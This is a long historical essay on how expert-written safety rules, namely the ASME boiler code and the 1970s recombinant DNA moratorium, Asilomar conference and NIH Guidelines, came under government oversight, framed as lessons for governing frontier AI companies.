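# Scientists, industry and the state: how rules written by experts became government oversight, and what this implies for AI

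## Who makes the rules for a new technology

A new technology usually reaches laboratories and markets before any law deals with it. At that stage the people who understand it best are the ones building it, and several times in the last century they wrote its first rules. Biologists did so in the 1970s for recombinant DNA, which is DNA spliced together from different organisms. They began with a moratorium, an agreed halt to a kind of work until rules for it exist. Nuclear physicists, embryo researchers, stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and makers of synthetic DNA have also had their own rules, and in each case a government later adopted, supervised or replaced them. The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) have published safety rules for themselves as well, and in 2026 the leading ones are planning a shared standards body.

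Self-regulation usually means that people write and enforce the rules that bind them, without legal force. Formalisation happens when a government gives voluntary rules official force. Overseeing a technology involves at least four jobs, which different people can hold, but people debating self-regulation and formalisation often assume there is one rule-maker, either the experts or the state.

### Four jobs and a boiler

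Regulating a new technology involves four jobs: noticing the hazard, writing a standard that sets what counts as safe enough, checking whether people comply, and holding the power to punish those who don't. The regulation of American steam boilers is an old example of how separate these jobs can become.

In the 1850s boilers in the United States exploded at a rate of almost one every four days, according to a company history from the insurer Munich Re. Most people put the explosions down to acts of God, and factory owners simply expected to lose a worker or two. Some young businessmen in Hartford, Connecticut, who worked with steam power, disagreed, and in 1857 they formed a club to discuss the science. Several of them later founded a boiler insurance company. (Munich Re now owns that company, so it has some interest in telling the story this way.)

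People knew boilers were dangerous years before there was a standard for them. More than 2,000 boilers exploded in the decade after engineers founded the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) in 1880, according to ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam*. On March 10, 1905, a boiler at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, shot up through three floors and the roof. The explosion and the fires after it killed 58 people and injured 117. The state acted before the engineers did, by the account in ASME's *140 Years and Counting*. Massachusetts set up a five-man Board of Boiler Rules, which published the state's rules in 1908. ASME formed its own committee in 1911 and in 1915 published a national code that every state could share.

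That text was 114 small pages long and had no legal force until states began adopting it, one after another. The National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors' *Tabulation of ASME Boiler and Pressure Vessel Codes* (2024) lists the code's section on power boilers as a legal requirement in 48 of the 50 states, all but Idaho and Wyoming.

The states could make the code law without copying it out. A legislature or agency can pass a short rule that names a document published elsewhere and makes it binding, which lawyers call incorporation by reference. The Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR 2.00* (2025), for example, "adopts by reference" the power boiler section of ASME's 2021 code. Federal agencies do the same with many kinds of private standard. The Regulatory Review's *Introducing Incorporation by Reference* (2022) explains that this gives binding legal effect to material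 that never appears in the government's own published rules.

Here too, people other than the rule writers check compliance and punish violations. Under the Massachusetts Board of Boiler Rules' *522 CMR 1.00*, the state's general boiler regulation, a state inspector does the first inspection of each steam boiler, and insurance company employees with a state certificate of competency can do later ones. The insurer has its own reason to inspect carefully, because it pays if the boiler explodes. The state itself punishes violations. Under the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 80*, anyone who breaks the board's rules or the code on a heating boiler can face a fine of up to $500, six months in prison, or both. The state fire marshal can also impose civil fines of up to $5,000 for breaches of most of the boiler statute.

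The officials who enforced the code saw themselves as allies, not rivals, of the engineers who wrote it. In 1919 Ohio's chief boiler inspector, Carl Myers, and six other chief inspectors founded the National Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel Inspectors so that every state would hold inspectors to the same qualifications. Two years later, according to the National Board, Myers described this group of public officials as "the enforcement body of the ASME Boiler Code Committee", which was private.

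### Experts and industries

It matters whether an expert community or an industry body writes the private rules, because the two give up different things when they accept a limit. An expert community consists of the scientists or engineers who understand a technology from working on it, whoever employs them. An industry body is an organisation that competing firms set up and pay for, to make or check their own rules. Both count as "insiders", and writers on self-regulation sometimes treat them as one group.

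Scientists who restrict their own research lose experiments, and perhaps a discovery that a less scrupulous rival will make first. They may also be the people closest to the hazard. A firm that restricts its own products loses sales, but it may gain from a rule that reassures customers, keeps legislators away, or costs a smaller competitor more. Scientists also have careers and grants to protect, but their incentives differ enough from those of firms that a restraint which held among a few hundred researchers is weak evidence that a similar one will hold among companies.

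Political scientists call a network of experts who share knowledge and norms an "epistemic community". In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer (2024) cites a body of work that finds such communities important wherever a technology has been governed successfully.

Real committees tend to mix the two types. ASME is a society of engineers, and volunteers write its code. Yet Edward Meier, who proposed the code in 1911, was president of ASME and of a boiler company at the same time, and was active in the boiler manufacturers' trade association. ASME records that the committee's chairman, John Stevens, was a consulting engineer who had been a regulator on the Massachusetts state board.

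### The case for leaving rules to insiders

The usual first argument for letting private groups write technical standards is that they have expertise the government lacks. ASME reports that more than 800 volunteers, including metallurgists, chemists, physicists and civil engineers, were working on the boiler code at any one time in the early 2000s. No state boiler department could hire that range of people. U.S. federal policy reflects this argument by telling agencies to prefer private standards to ones the government would write for itself. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that studies how agencies work, lists access to private expertise and resources among the main reasons for incorporation by reference.

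The gap between what companies know and what regulators know may be wider for AI. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, argues that a regulator would need details of training data, training methods and safety tests that are either trade secrets or know-how in employees' heads. Government pay scales and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could interpret those details. Thomas, a law student at Harvard, is arguing for a particular kind of industry body, but almost any scheme has the problem that regulators struggle to see inside the firms.

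But technical knowledge only partly qualifies someone to make the rules. An engineer can calculate the pressure at which a steel plate will fail, but can't use metallurgy to decide how wide a safety margin factory owners should pay for, or how many deaths are tolerable in exchange for cheap steam.

The other argument is about speed. A technology tends to change faster than legislators and officials can rewrite the law on it, which is known as the pacing problem. Incorporation by reference is a small-scale example. ASME releases a new edition of the boiler code every two years, but a federal agency may adopt only a specific version of a private standard. ACUS explains that when a new edition appears, the agency has to amend its regulation, which can mean a full round of public notice and comment. State rules can also be tied to a single edition. The Illinois Board of Boiler and Pressure Vessel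 Rules' *Incorporation of National Standards*, as amended in April 2026, adopts the 2025 boiler code and excludes "any later editions or amendments". Massachusetts still named the 2021 edition in January 2025.

Adopting new editions of a standard automatically would be quicker, but a private committee could then change the law by publishing a new edition. Some agencies instead choose not to penalise firms for following a newer edition that the agency judges at least as good as the old one. ACUS wants agencies that do this to publish the principles they apply.

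A firm or committee that can tighten its own voluntary rule in a week can loosen it just as quickly.

### The case for the state

Economists and political scientists would start with the collective action problem, in which each party would accept a restraint if all the others did, but none will accept it alone. Steam boilers are an example. A typical boiler driving machinery ran at 30 pounds per square inch in 1850 and 80 in 1890. According to ASME's history, many owners raised the pressure to get more work out of their machines. An owner who alone kept the pressure low would have produced less than competitors and still lived among their dangerous boilers. Thomas describes the same problem for AI companies. A company that spends more on safety will release its models later, lose customers, and may lose the investors who would have funded the next model. A rule that binds every competitor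 removes this disadvantage, while a voluntary rule removes it only as long as they all follow it.

The second worry is capture, in which a rule-maker serves those it regulates instead of the public. An industry body is exposed to this from the start, because the regulated firms pay for it and often sit on its board. They can write rules that are too soft, or rules that are strict in the wrong places to keep newcomers out. John C. Parker, a Philadelphia engineer in the boiler business, made the second kind of accusation about the boiler code in 1914, when he wrote to ASME accusing it of underhanded dealings and of trying to sabotage his company and others. Parker had an obvious interest of his own, and some other manufacturers simply disliked limits on steam pressure. Outsiders often find it difficult to tell whether a standard has been captured or is sound but unpopular with some firms.

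Industry can capture state agencies too, so the argument supports supervision more clearly than it supports government drafting. Thomas concedes that capture is a real danger for an industry body but replies that every scheme faces it, including the present one, in which technology companies lobby out of public view. That reply is fair, but it leaves open whether some arrangements make capture easier than others, a question historical cases can help answer.

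A different objection concerns legitimacy, and it would apply even to a wise and honest private committee. People subject to a rule have some claim to influence it, and at the very least to read it. The Massachusetts boiler board must hold public hearings every May and November on petitions to change its rules, and must advertise proposed changes in newspapers in six cities before a further hearing. Private bodies can copy such procedures, and federal policy reserves the label "voluntary consensus standard" for standards from bodies with open and balanced processes and a right of appeal, but outsiders cannot vote a private committee out.

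Getting access to a rule can also be difficult, because the organisations that write standards often fund the work by selling copies. The Congressional Research Service's *Copyright in Standards Incorporated by Reference into Law* (2025) traces the resulting lawsuits. In one, a private organisation had licensed its model building code to Massachusetts, sold the book as the state's official code, and then sued a competitor for printing it. A federal appeals court suggested in 1980 that anyone could copy the text once it was law, because people must be able to find out what the law requires. Another appeals court held this outright in 2002, after Peter Veeck posted the building code of two Texas towns online. Two others have held that a private standard does not automatically lose its copyright when a government adopts it. Courts are still considering the question, and the American National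 Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) issued new advice to standards organisations after another appeals ruling in April 2026.

An expert community can shame its members and an industry body can expel them, but neither can do much about someone who never joined. Parker could reject the ASME code while it was voluntary. Once a state had adopted it, a manufacturer who wanted to sell boilers there had to comply or persuade the state to change the rule.

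### Degrees of official force

Formalisation comes in several strengths, and it helps to picture them as a ladder.

The weakest kind of rule is the voluntary code. It binds only those who accept it, and anyone who breaks it risks at most a damaged reputation or expulsion from an association. The ASME code of 1915 was voluntary when it was first published.

The next step up is the funding condition, a rule that binds only those who take a government's money, and who can lose it if they break the rule. Governments can impose one quickly because it often needs no new statute. The American rules for recombinant DNA were funding conditions, and the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) of the National Institutes of Health advised on them. They did not bind laboratories funded only by private money.

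The next type is the self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry body with legal power over its members. Thomas distinguishes it from a voluntary club by its statutory authority, compulsory membership and supervision by a government agency. The industry still drafts the rules and does most of the policing, but the agency can reject a rule, and a firm that leaves the SRO must also leave the business. The standard American example is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which brokerage firms must join to trade.

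The top rung of the ladder is the statutory licence, where a legislature makes an activity illegal without a permit. For example, the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 8* prohibits anyone from running a boiler that is subject to inspection until it has passed and the certificate is displayed in the boiler room. The technical rules behind that certificate still come largely from ASME's engineers, so a rule's place on the ladder reflects its legal force but is a poor guide to who wrote it.

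Rules do not have to move through the levels of oversight in order. A government can become involved at any level, and it can later reduce its role or withdraw.

Vermeer, who compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, concluded that for the technologies with the greatest impact some interaction between public and private actors is unavoidable. If so, "experts or the state?" is too coarse a question to ask of any particular technology. Five narrower ones can be put to every case:

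1. Who spotted the hazard, and did they have anything to lose by saying so?
2. Who wrote the rule?
3. Who checked compliance, and who paid the checkers?
4. Who could punish a breach, and could they reach people who had never agreed to the rule?
5. What changed when the state stepped in: the text of the rule, the people it covered, or only the penalty for breaking it?

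## Recombinant DNA, 1971 to 1976: from a scientists' moratorium to federal guidelines

In July 1974 eleven American biologists asked colleagues around the world to stop certain experiments that a new technique had just made possible. Within two years the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, had issued detailed safety rules for the technique and made them a condition of its grants. Scientists designed most of the rules, but NIH made the final decision on how strict they should be.

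To make recombinant DNA, a biologist cuts DNA from two different organisms with an enzyme that can leave matching "sticky" ends, then mixes the fragments so that pieces from one organism join to pieces from the other. One piece is the vector, usually the DNA of a virus or a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry apart from their chromosome. The vector carries the foreign DNA into a host cell, which copies that DNA each time it divides. The usual host in the early experiments was the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, and by 1974 biologists had used it to copy DNA from toads and fruit flies.

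### Berg's experiment and Pollack's objection

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, wanted to know whether a virus could carry a foreign gene into animal cells. In the spring of 1971 his laboratory was preparing to join bacterial genes for digesting the sugar galactose to the DNA of SV40, a monkey virus. Berg also planned to put the hybrid DNA into *E. coli*. His graduate student Janet Mertz described the plan that June at a workshop at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, where Robert Pollack, a 31-year-old microbiologist, was teaching. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Pollack telephoned Berg on June 28 to object.

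Pollack worried about putting SV40 genes into *E. coli*. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Bacteria carrying SV40 genes might spread among people in a way the virus alone could not. Pollack later called the situation a "pre-Hiroshima condition".

Some evidence suggested that SV40 did not make people ill. Early polio vaccine had accidentally contained it because the makers grew the vaccine virus in monkey kidney cells. Millions of people had received SV40 as a result, and *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (Singer, 1977) reported no sign that it had made them ill. But that evidence was about the virus itself, and nobody had observed its genes multiplying inside a gut bacterium.

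Berg asked other scientists what they thought, and in the autumn he postponed the *E. coli* step. Pollack had no stake in the experiment and risked little by warning him, but Berg risked letting a rival do the work first.

A smaller dispute the same summer gave more reason to doubt that voluntary rules would work. Andrew Lewis, a young virologist at NIH, had hybrids of SV40 and a respiratory virus, and other laboratories wanted samples. Lewis was reluctant to share them unless the recipients acknowledged the possible hazard and agreed to take precautions. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure and by then director of Cold Spring Harbor, told Lewis there were ways to force him to share them. NIH eventually backed Lewis and had outside researchers sign a memorandum before they received the viruses. Fredrickson notes that a number of those who signed it broke it.

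Berg also asked Pollack to help organise a meeting on the hazards of tumour viruses. About 100 scientists attended it in January 1973 at the Asilomar conference centre in Pacific Grove, California, two years before the famous conference there. They found no evidence that any known virus caused cancer in people, but they disagreed about how much risk was acceptable. Francis Black of Yale suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer. Watson replied that the dead could easily be people with no connection to the research.

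### Two public letters

Splicing DNA soon became much easier. In 1972 a student in Herbert Boyer's laboratory in San Francisco isolated the enzyme EcoRI, and Mertz discovered that it left sticky ends wherever it cut. Boyer and Stanley Cohen of Stanford then used it to join two plasmids, each carrying resistance to a different antibiotic, and put the result into *E. coli*.

Boyer mentioned this work at the 1973 Gordon Conference on Nucleic Acids, an informal summer meeting. Two researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer of NIH and Dieter Söll of Yale, to make time to discuss the hazards. The next morning, the scientists still there took about half an hour to vote to send a letter to the National Academy of Sciences, the private body that advises the government on science, and its Institute of Medicine. The letter would ask for a committee to study the problem and recommend guidelines if it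 saw a need. They also agreed to publish the letter, which brought the question to people outside their field. Fredrickson dates the meeting to June, but NIH's official chronology gives July, the month on Singer and Söll's letter.

The Academy asked Berg to lead the committee. He and six colleagues met for a day at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on April 17, 1974, and four more scientists signed the result, including Boyer and Cohen. *Science* published it on July 26 as Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues' *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974). It soon became known as the Berg letter, and it had four requests:

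1. Scientists everywhere should voluntarily put off two types of experiment. Type 1 would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. Type 2 would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria or to other viral DNA.
2. Scientists should think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial vectors.
3. The director of NIH should consider setting up a committee to oversee research on the hazards, develop ways to limit the spread of the molecules, and write guidelines.
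4. Scientists from around the world should meet early in 1975 to decide what to do next.

The moratorium covered only two kinds of experiment. The signers admitted that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile work would be delayed or might never happen.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the moratorium as the first in the history of science and as universally observed. Time's *Doomsday* names one precedent for such self-policing, the physicists who in 1939 asked colleagues to stop publishing atomic data. Universal compliance is hard to verify because the signers had no inspectors and relied on scientists to report what they were doing. Still, some scientists clearly did stop. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, promised in a 16-page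 memorandum to end Type 1 experiments already under way in his laboratory. Few laboratories could do this work in 1974, and the promised meeting was only months away, so the signers were asking for much less than an open-ended halt.

Some scientists resented it all the same. Ephraim Anderson, who ran a British public health laboratory, read the letter in *Nature*, where a missing word made it seem to ban his long-standing research. He wrote to the journal that he wished the Americans had been less pompous.

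### NIH's advisory committee

NIH acted on the third request before the scientists held their conference. On October 7, 1974, it established the committee that became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), according to the chronology in the National Institutes of Health's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976). Berg's group had proposed the committee, and the Asilomar conference, which opened on February 24, 1975, gave it a first draft to work from. Accounts that credit Asilomar with creating the RAC are therefore mistaken.

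The committee's job was to devise guidelines for researchers and to advise NIH and its parent health department on how to limit the spread of recombinant molecules, but it could not punish anyone.

Singer lists the committee's members as of July 1, 1976, a week after NIH released the Guidelines. DeWitt Stetten, NIH's deputy director for science, chaired it, and the other 13 members included geneticists, microbiologists, a virologist and a paediatrician. Eight of the 14 had been at Asilomar. Curtiss was a member, as was David Hogness of Stanford, who had signed the Berg letter. The only non-scientist was Emmette Redford, a professor of government at the University of Texas, and the committee itself had asked for someone from outside science.

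### The Asilomar conference

The organisers were Berg, David Baltimore of MIT, Richard Roblin of Harvard, Singer, and Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England. *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference* records 155 participants: 83 from American institutions, 51 from abroad and 21 from the news media. NIH's chronology gives a rounded total of 150. NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for the conference, and Singer worked at NIH, so the scientists were not acting entirely apart from the state.

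Baltimore opened the meeting by telling participants that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Three working groups had prepared reports, on plasmids and bacterial viruses, on animal viruses, and on DNA from animals and plants. The first group proposed an elaborate set of restrictions. Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist, feared that they would become law. Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, now wanted the moratorium to end without these restrictions, and Singer asked him what had changed in six months.

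The virus group wanted to apply the National Cancer Institute's existing rules for moderately dangerous tumour viruses to most of its experiments. Andrew Lewis refused to sign and wrote a one-page minority report. He thought the work should wait until biologists had developed vectors that were safe at least in theory. A day later the group produced a new version that called for weakened organisms as well as secure laboratories, and everyone signed.

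Much of the solution came from Brenner, who led a session on biological containment, the use of bacteria and vectors too weak to survive outside the laboratory. A spill would then be less dangerous, and scientists could resume more experiments without doing each one in a high-security building. Some participants stayed up that night designing a safer virus vector.

On the third evening a panel of lawyers described what might happen if the scientists got it wrong. Alexander Capron of the University of Pennsylvania told them to expect public and government bodies to demand a say. Roger Dworkin of Indiana University explained negligence, strict liability (where an injured person need not prove carelessness) and workers' compensation, and added that the secretary of labor might end up with the final say over their laboratories under workplace safety law. Fredrickson, who was not at the conference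 and worked from tapes, archives and interviews, believes that these warnings made the scientists more determined to show that they could finish the job themselves. The organisers did spend that night writing a statement for everyone to vote on.

The last session began at 8:30 the next morning and had to end by noon. Berg wanted an informal consensus, but Brenner forced a vote on whether work should resume with appropriate safeguards, and an overwhelming majority voted that it should. The details were harder to settle. Participants argued over which experiments belonged at which level, and one complained that the organisers had "prostituted" his working group's report. As the lunch bell rang, Berg called for a show of hands on the whole statement. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen.

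Four or five people voted no at Asilomar. Fredrickson names Lederberg, Watson and Cohen. Waclaw Szybalski of Wisconsin and Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris later said that they had voted no too. Their reasons probably differed. Szybalski was on the RAC by July 1976, so his vote did not keep him out of the rule-making that followed.

Berg and colleagues described the acceptance as nearly unanimous, which is accurate for the principles, but they rewrote the text afterwards using the votes and written comments. The Academy approved it in May. The published *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sorts experiments into minimal, low, moderate and high risk and matches each level to a set of precautions. Researchers doing minimal-risk work had to wear laboratory coats and could not eat or smoke at the bench, while high-risk work required air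 locks, showers and treated exhaust air. The scientists thought some experiments should not happen yet even with the strictest precautions, including any that used DNA from highly dangerous microbes or the genes for toxins.

The participants settled much less about enforcement. The draft statement had a section on monitoring compliance, but they never discussed it, and the organisers left it out of the final version, partly because it applied mainly to American institutions. The organisers sent the Academy a separate outline of how monitoring might work.

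### What the conference left out

Sheldon Krimsky, who wrote a history of the controversy, criticised the organisers for treating recombinant DNA as a problem of laboratory safety. Sheila Jasanoff and Benjamin Hurlbut, who study the politics of science, later made the same criticism. On this view, the specialists set aside weapons, ethics and commerce, and then decided a question that concerned the public without consulting it.

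The conference papers support much of this. The *Summary Statement* does not discuss weapons or patents, and it treats industrial use mainly as a problem for later. Yet commercial use was already close. Stanford and the University of California had made a patent claim on the technique that Boyer and Cohen developed, and this claim was an issue for NIH by 1976. That September, NIH also included "possible deliberate misuse" in its list of issues.

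Ethics was on the programme, together with law, as one of five subjects. But according to Fredrickson, the lawyers talked mostly about liability and regulation.

Some scientists objected at the time to the public's absence. Science for the People, an activist group, sent the conference an open letter whose signers included Jonathan Beckwith, who had led the first team to isolate a gene. The signers doubted that molecular biologists could regulate the field wisely on their own, and they wanted the moratorium to continue until the public could take part. Participants received copies but never formally discussed the letter. Sixteen reporters attended, on condition that they file nothing until the conference ended.

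The organisers explained in their report to the Academy that they had limited attendance to get a productive scientific discussion and a frank search for risks. They invited people who were doing the work or planning to, and others with special knowledge of the hazards. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who later served three terms on the RAC, also defends the meeting in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He concedes that the invitation list was narrow and the meeting semi-private, but regards these objections as quibbles compared with the agreement it reached.

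That is a reasonable defence of a technical meeting, but a weaker one for deciding how much risk laboratory staff and neighbours should bear, which Black and Watson had already shown was not a technical question. The guests also lacked some relevant expertise. When Anderson asked the plasmid group which members had handled microbes that could start an epidemic, they admitted they had too little experience. Kourilsky noticed that there were no ecologists who took a global view, although a central worry was what escaped bacteria would do in the wild.

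### Sixteen months of drafting

The RAC first met immediately after the conference and recommended the Asilomar proposals as interim rules, which NIH accepted. A subcommittee under Hogness then wrote a fuller draft, and the RAC revised it at Woods Hole, Massachusetts, in July 1975. Many scientists wrote to complain, most of them that the draft was too lax. A second subcommittee under Elizabeth Kutter, a biophysicist, produced another version. In December the RAC met in La Jolla, California, compared the three versions and voted on them item by item.

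The draft went to Donald Fredrickson, by then director of NIH, who later wrote a history of these events. On February 9 and 10, 1976, he presented it to a separate advisory committee and additional consultants on law, ethics, consumer affairs and the environment at an open meeting where members of the public could testify. This meeting was the main chance for outsiders to influence the rules, and it came a year after Asilomar, when a complete draft already existed.

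The hearing led to changes. The RAC's draft would have allowed the release of modified organisms after enough tests, but Fredrickson banned deliberate release altogether. At his request, the RAC reconsidered several other points. It raised the precautions for DNA from bacteria that do not naturally swap genes with *E. coli*. For DNA from the embryonic tissue of cold-blooded vertebrates, it voted eight to four for lighter precautions, and Fredrickson accepted this. He overruled the committee when it suggested that the simplest laboratories might not need a local safety review.

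The public witnesses and the scientists also disagreed about whether the rules should have legal force. Some witnesses wanted federal regulations, while scientists generally wanted guidelines that NIH could change quickly. The scientists' concern was a version of the pacing problem, in which rules fall behind the technology they govern. Fredrickson chose guidelines and left regulation to be considered later.

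Fredrickson released the guidelines on June 23, 1976, and they took effect the same day. In a press release, the National Institutes of Health (1976) described them as stricter than the Asilomar recommendations. NIH had not yet finished the environmental review that federal law normally requires first. Fredrickson went ahead because any delay would have left the weaker Asilomar rules in place.

### How the Guidelines worked

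An investigator first had to check a list of prohibited experiments. NIH barred its researchers from:

- using DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing microbes, or from tumour viruses that the National Cancer Institute rated as a moderate risk;
- deliberately splicing in genes for powerful toxins, such as botulinum toxin or snake venom;
- making plant diseases more severe or able to attack more species;
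- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment;
- giving microbes a drug resistance they do not acquire naturally, if this could make a medical or farm drug less useful;
- growing more than 10 litres of a culture known to make a harmful product, unless the RAC granted an exception.

An experiment that was not on the list needed two kinds of containment, in case one failed. Physical containment had four levels. P1 was ordinary good practice in a microbiology laboratory. P2 and P3 added protections such as safety cabinets and, at P3, air pressure lower than in the rest of the building. P4 was an isolated facility of the kind built for the deadliest germs, which let no untreated air or waste escape.

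Biological containment had three levels for the standard laboratory strain, *E. coli* K-12. EK1 meant K-12 with ordinary vectors that do not spread easily. For EK2, scientists had to weaken the bacterium, the vector or both, and show that no more than one in 100 million bacteria would retain the test gene outside special laboratory conditions. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals, including primates or humans. The RAC had to evaluate each EK2 or EK3 system before anyone could use it.

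The required combination depended mainly on the source of the foreign DNA. These were the main levels for *E. coli* K-12, excluding sources known to carry toxins or disease. For all sources except viruses, the levels apply to "shotgun" experiments, which use a mixture of fragments from an organism's whole DNA.

| Source of foreign DNA | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Harmless bacteria that swap genes with *E. coli* in nature | P1 and EK1 |
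| Plants | P2 and EK1 |
| Cold-blooded vertebrates | P2 and EK2 |
| Birds, and mammals other than primates | P3 and EK2 |
| Primates, including humans | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| Animal viruses | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

The levels rise as the source gets closer to humans, for two reasons. Human-like genes might make bacteria produce a hormone or enzyme that acts on people, and tissue from a close relative is more likely to carry an undetected virus that infects us. Both reasons were informed guesses. The RAC wrote that scientists could guess at, speculate about or vote on the hazards, but could not know them without data.

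Investigators could lower the required containment level by learning more about the DNA they were using. In Singer's example, a mixture of bird DNA fragments required P3 physical containment and EK2 biological containment. If a researcher first purified one fragment to 99 percent and showed that it had no harmful genes, either level could drop by one step.

### Berg's experiment under the 1976 rules

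The ban on tumour viruses did not cover the experiment that Berg had shelved, because the National Cancer Institute rated SV40 as low risk. Since Berg planned to put SV40 DNA into *E. coli*, the experiment fell under the rule for animal viruses, which required either P4 and EK2 or P3 and EK3. As late as January 1977, nobody had submitted an EK3 system for approval, so the second option could not yet be used.

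That left P4 and EK2. The country had few P4 facilities, and the RAC had approved its first EK2 system only in April 1976. Berg would probably have had to redesign the experiment around one of the few approved vectors. If he had then isolated a clone and shown that it contained no harmful part of the virus, he could have moved it to a P3 laboratory. For this kind of work, the scientists at Asilomar had asked for only the third of their four levels of physical containment, along with a weakened host and vector.

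The other half of his plan, to carry bacterial genes into animal cells, would have been easier. NIH allowed it at P3 if the SV40 was defective, the bacterial DNA was pure and free of toxin genes, and tests showed that the virus grew no better than usual in human cells.

Before the work began, Berg would have estimated the hazard himself and proposed the containment in his grant application. His university had to have a biohazards committee, the forerunner of today's institutional biosafety committees, to certify to NIH every year that the facilities, procedures and staff training were adequate. The scientists who reviewed the grant application for NIH independently assessed which containment level the experiment needed, which the university committee did not have to do. They could refer a disagreement to the RAC or to NIH's new Office of Recombinant DNA Activities.

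The institution that employed the researcher and received the grant was therefore responsible for day-to-day checking. NIH asked for the names and backgrounds of committee members and recommended that the minutes be open to the public, but the Guidelines did not create federal inspectors like the state officials who examined boilers.

### Who had to comply

The original Guidelines were a condition of funding, so they bound only research that NIH supported (Congressional Research Service, 1982). The possible loss of a grant was a serious threat to a university biologist in 1976, because most money for recombinant DNA research was federal. By January 1977 the National Science Foundation, the Defense Department, NASA and the federal energy research agency had said they would apply the same rules to their own grantees.

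Fredrickson also used gentler methods. NIH sent the Guidelines to about 25,000 grantees and contractors. He also planned to ask journal editors to have authors describe the containment they had used, so that anyone who had used too little would have to admit it in print or lie.

The guidelines did not bind companies. Fredrickson met industry representatives on June 2, three weeks before the release, and the drug manufacturers' association agreed to form a committee to consider whether the rules would suit its members. Fredrickson hoped that everyone would adopt them voluntarily, but members of Congress were soon drafting bills to cover privately funded work.

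## The RAC inside the health bureaucracy, 1976 to 2026

NIH attached its Guidelines to grants because it had no general power to regulate laboratories. Some officials in its parent department wanted formal regulations instead, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Oversight of Gene Transfer Research* (2014), but the department never issued them.

NIH could amend its grant terms by publishing a notice, without a vote in Congress, and it did so many times. But the terms did not bind privately funded work. A committee of federal agencies led by Fredrickson looked for an existing law that would cover everyone, and reported in March 1977 that none clearly did.

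### Cambridge writes its own law

Cambridge, Massachusetts, was the first American government to give recombinant DNA rules legal force. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, with the second-highest level of physical containment. Some of its biologists objected, including the Nobel laureate George Wald and Ruth Hubbard. Mayor Alfred Vellucci called a public hearing for June 23, 1976, which happened to be the day NIH released the Guidelines. After a second hearing in July, the city council called for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 work in the city, and later extended the halt. The city then appointed a review board of residents to study the question.

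The board's eight members included a former mayor who ran a heating-oil business, a structural engineer, a physician, a nun and Sheldon Krimsky, who later criticized Asilomar. None of them worked with recombinant DNA. They spent months hearing scientists on both sides, and in January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH Guidelines with some extra safeguards. In February the council made this law for every laboratory in Cambridge, whoever funded it.

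Like the states that adopted the boiler code, Cambridge made a text written by experts binding. The residents had an easier job than the RAC because they started from a finished document. Still, within a few months they learned enough to question the specialists and add to their rules, which counts against the view that only molecular biologists could judge the matter.

### Why Congress passed nothing

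Other towns began considering their own rules, and Maryland and New York passed state laws. Universities and companies faced possibly having to follow different rules in every college town, so some saw advantages in a single federal law.

Members of Congress proposed several bills in 1977 and 1978. According to the Institute of Medicine, the bills between them would have replaced the Guidelines with regulations, covered privately funded work, and created a national commission that reduced the role of NIH and of scientific experts. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts wanted the commission, while Representative Paul Rogers of Florida preferred to leave the power with the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare. Legislators also disagreed about whether a city like Cambridge could keep rules stricter than the federal ones.

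Biologists lobbied hard against Kennedy's commission, and the American Society for Microbiology played a prominent part. They feared that a statute would lock the 1976 guesses about risk into law just as evidence was emerging that those guesses had been too pessimistic. Kennedy stopped backing his bill in the autumn of 1977. A narrower House bill died without a floor vote in 1978, by which time there were still no known injuries from recombinant DNA.

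The lobbyists had an obvious interest in the result, and some had helped produce the reassuring evidence. That doesn't make the evidence wrong, but legislators were relying on scientists to tell them whether those same scientists needed regulation.

### Califano's revision

Joseph Califano, President Carter's health secretary, revised the Guidelines and so got part of what Congress had failed to pass. The new version, issued in December 1978, lowered containment requirements for many experiments and exempted some entirely. In return, the RAC grew to 25 members, with places for people who knew about law, public attitudes, the environment and occupational health, and universities had to put outsiders on their local biosafety committees.

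Accounts differ on when the RAC gained its public members. The Institute of Medicine credits Fredrickson with proposing that non-scientists hold a third of the seats on the original committee. LeRoy Walters, in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, dates the change to late 1978 and says that Califano prodded Fredrickson into it. Walters's date fits better with the July 1976 membership list, which has only one non-scientist.

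The revision also added a procedure for changing the guidelines. NIH had chosen guidelines for their flexibility, but Walters points out that the 1976 text didn't set out how to change them, so proposed revisions could look like attempts to break the rules. After 1978 NIH had to publish proposed major changes for comment and have the RAC discuss them in an open meeting before the director decided. But by early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the first to call for caution, was complaining that the RAC was turning into a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

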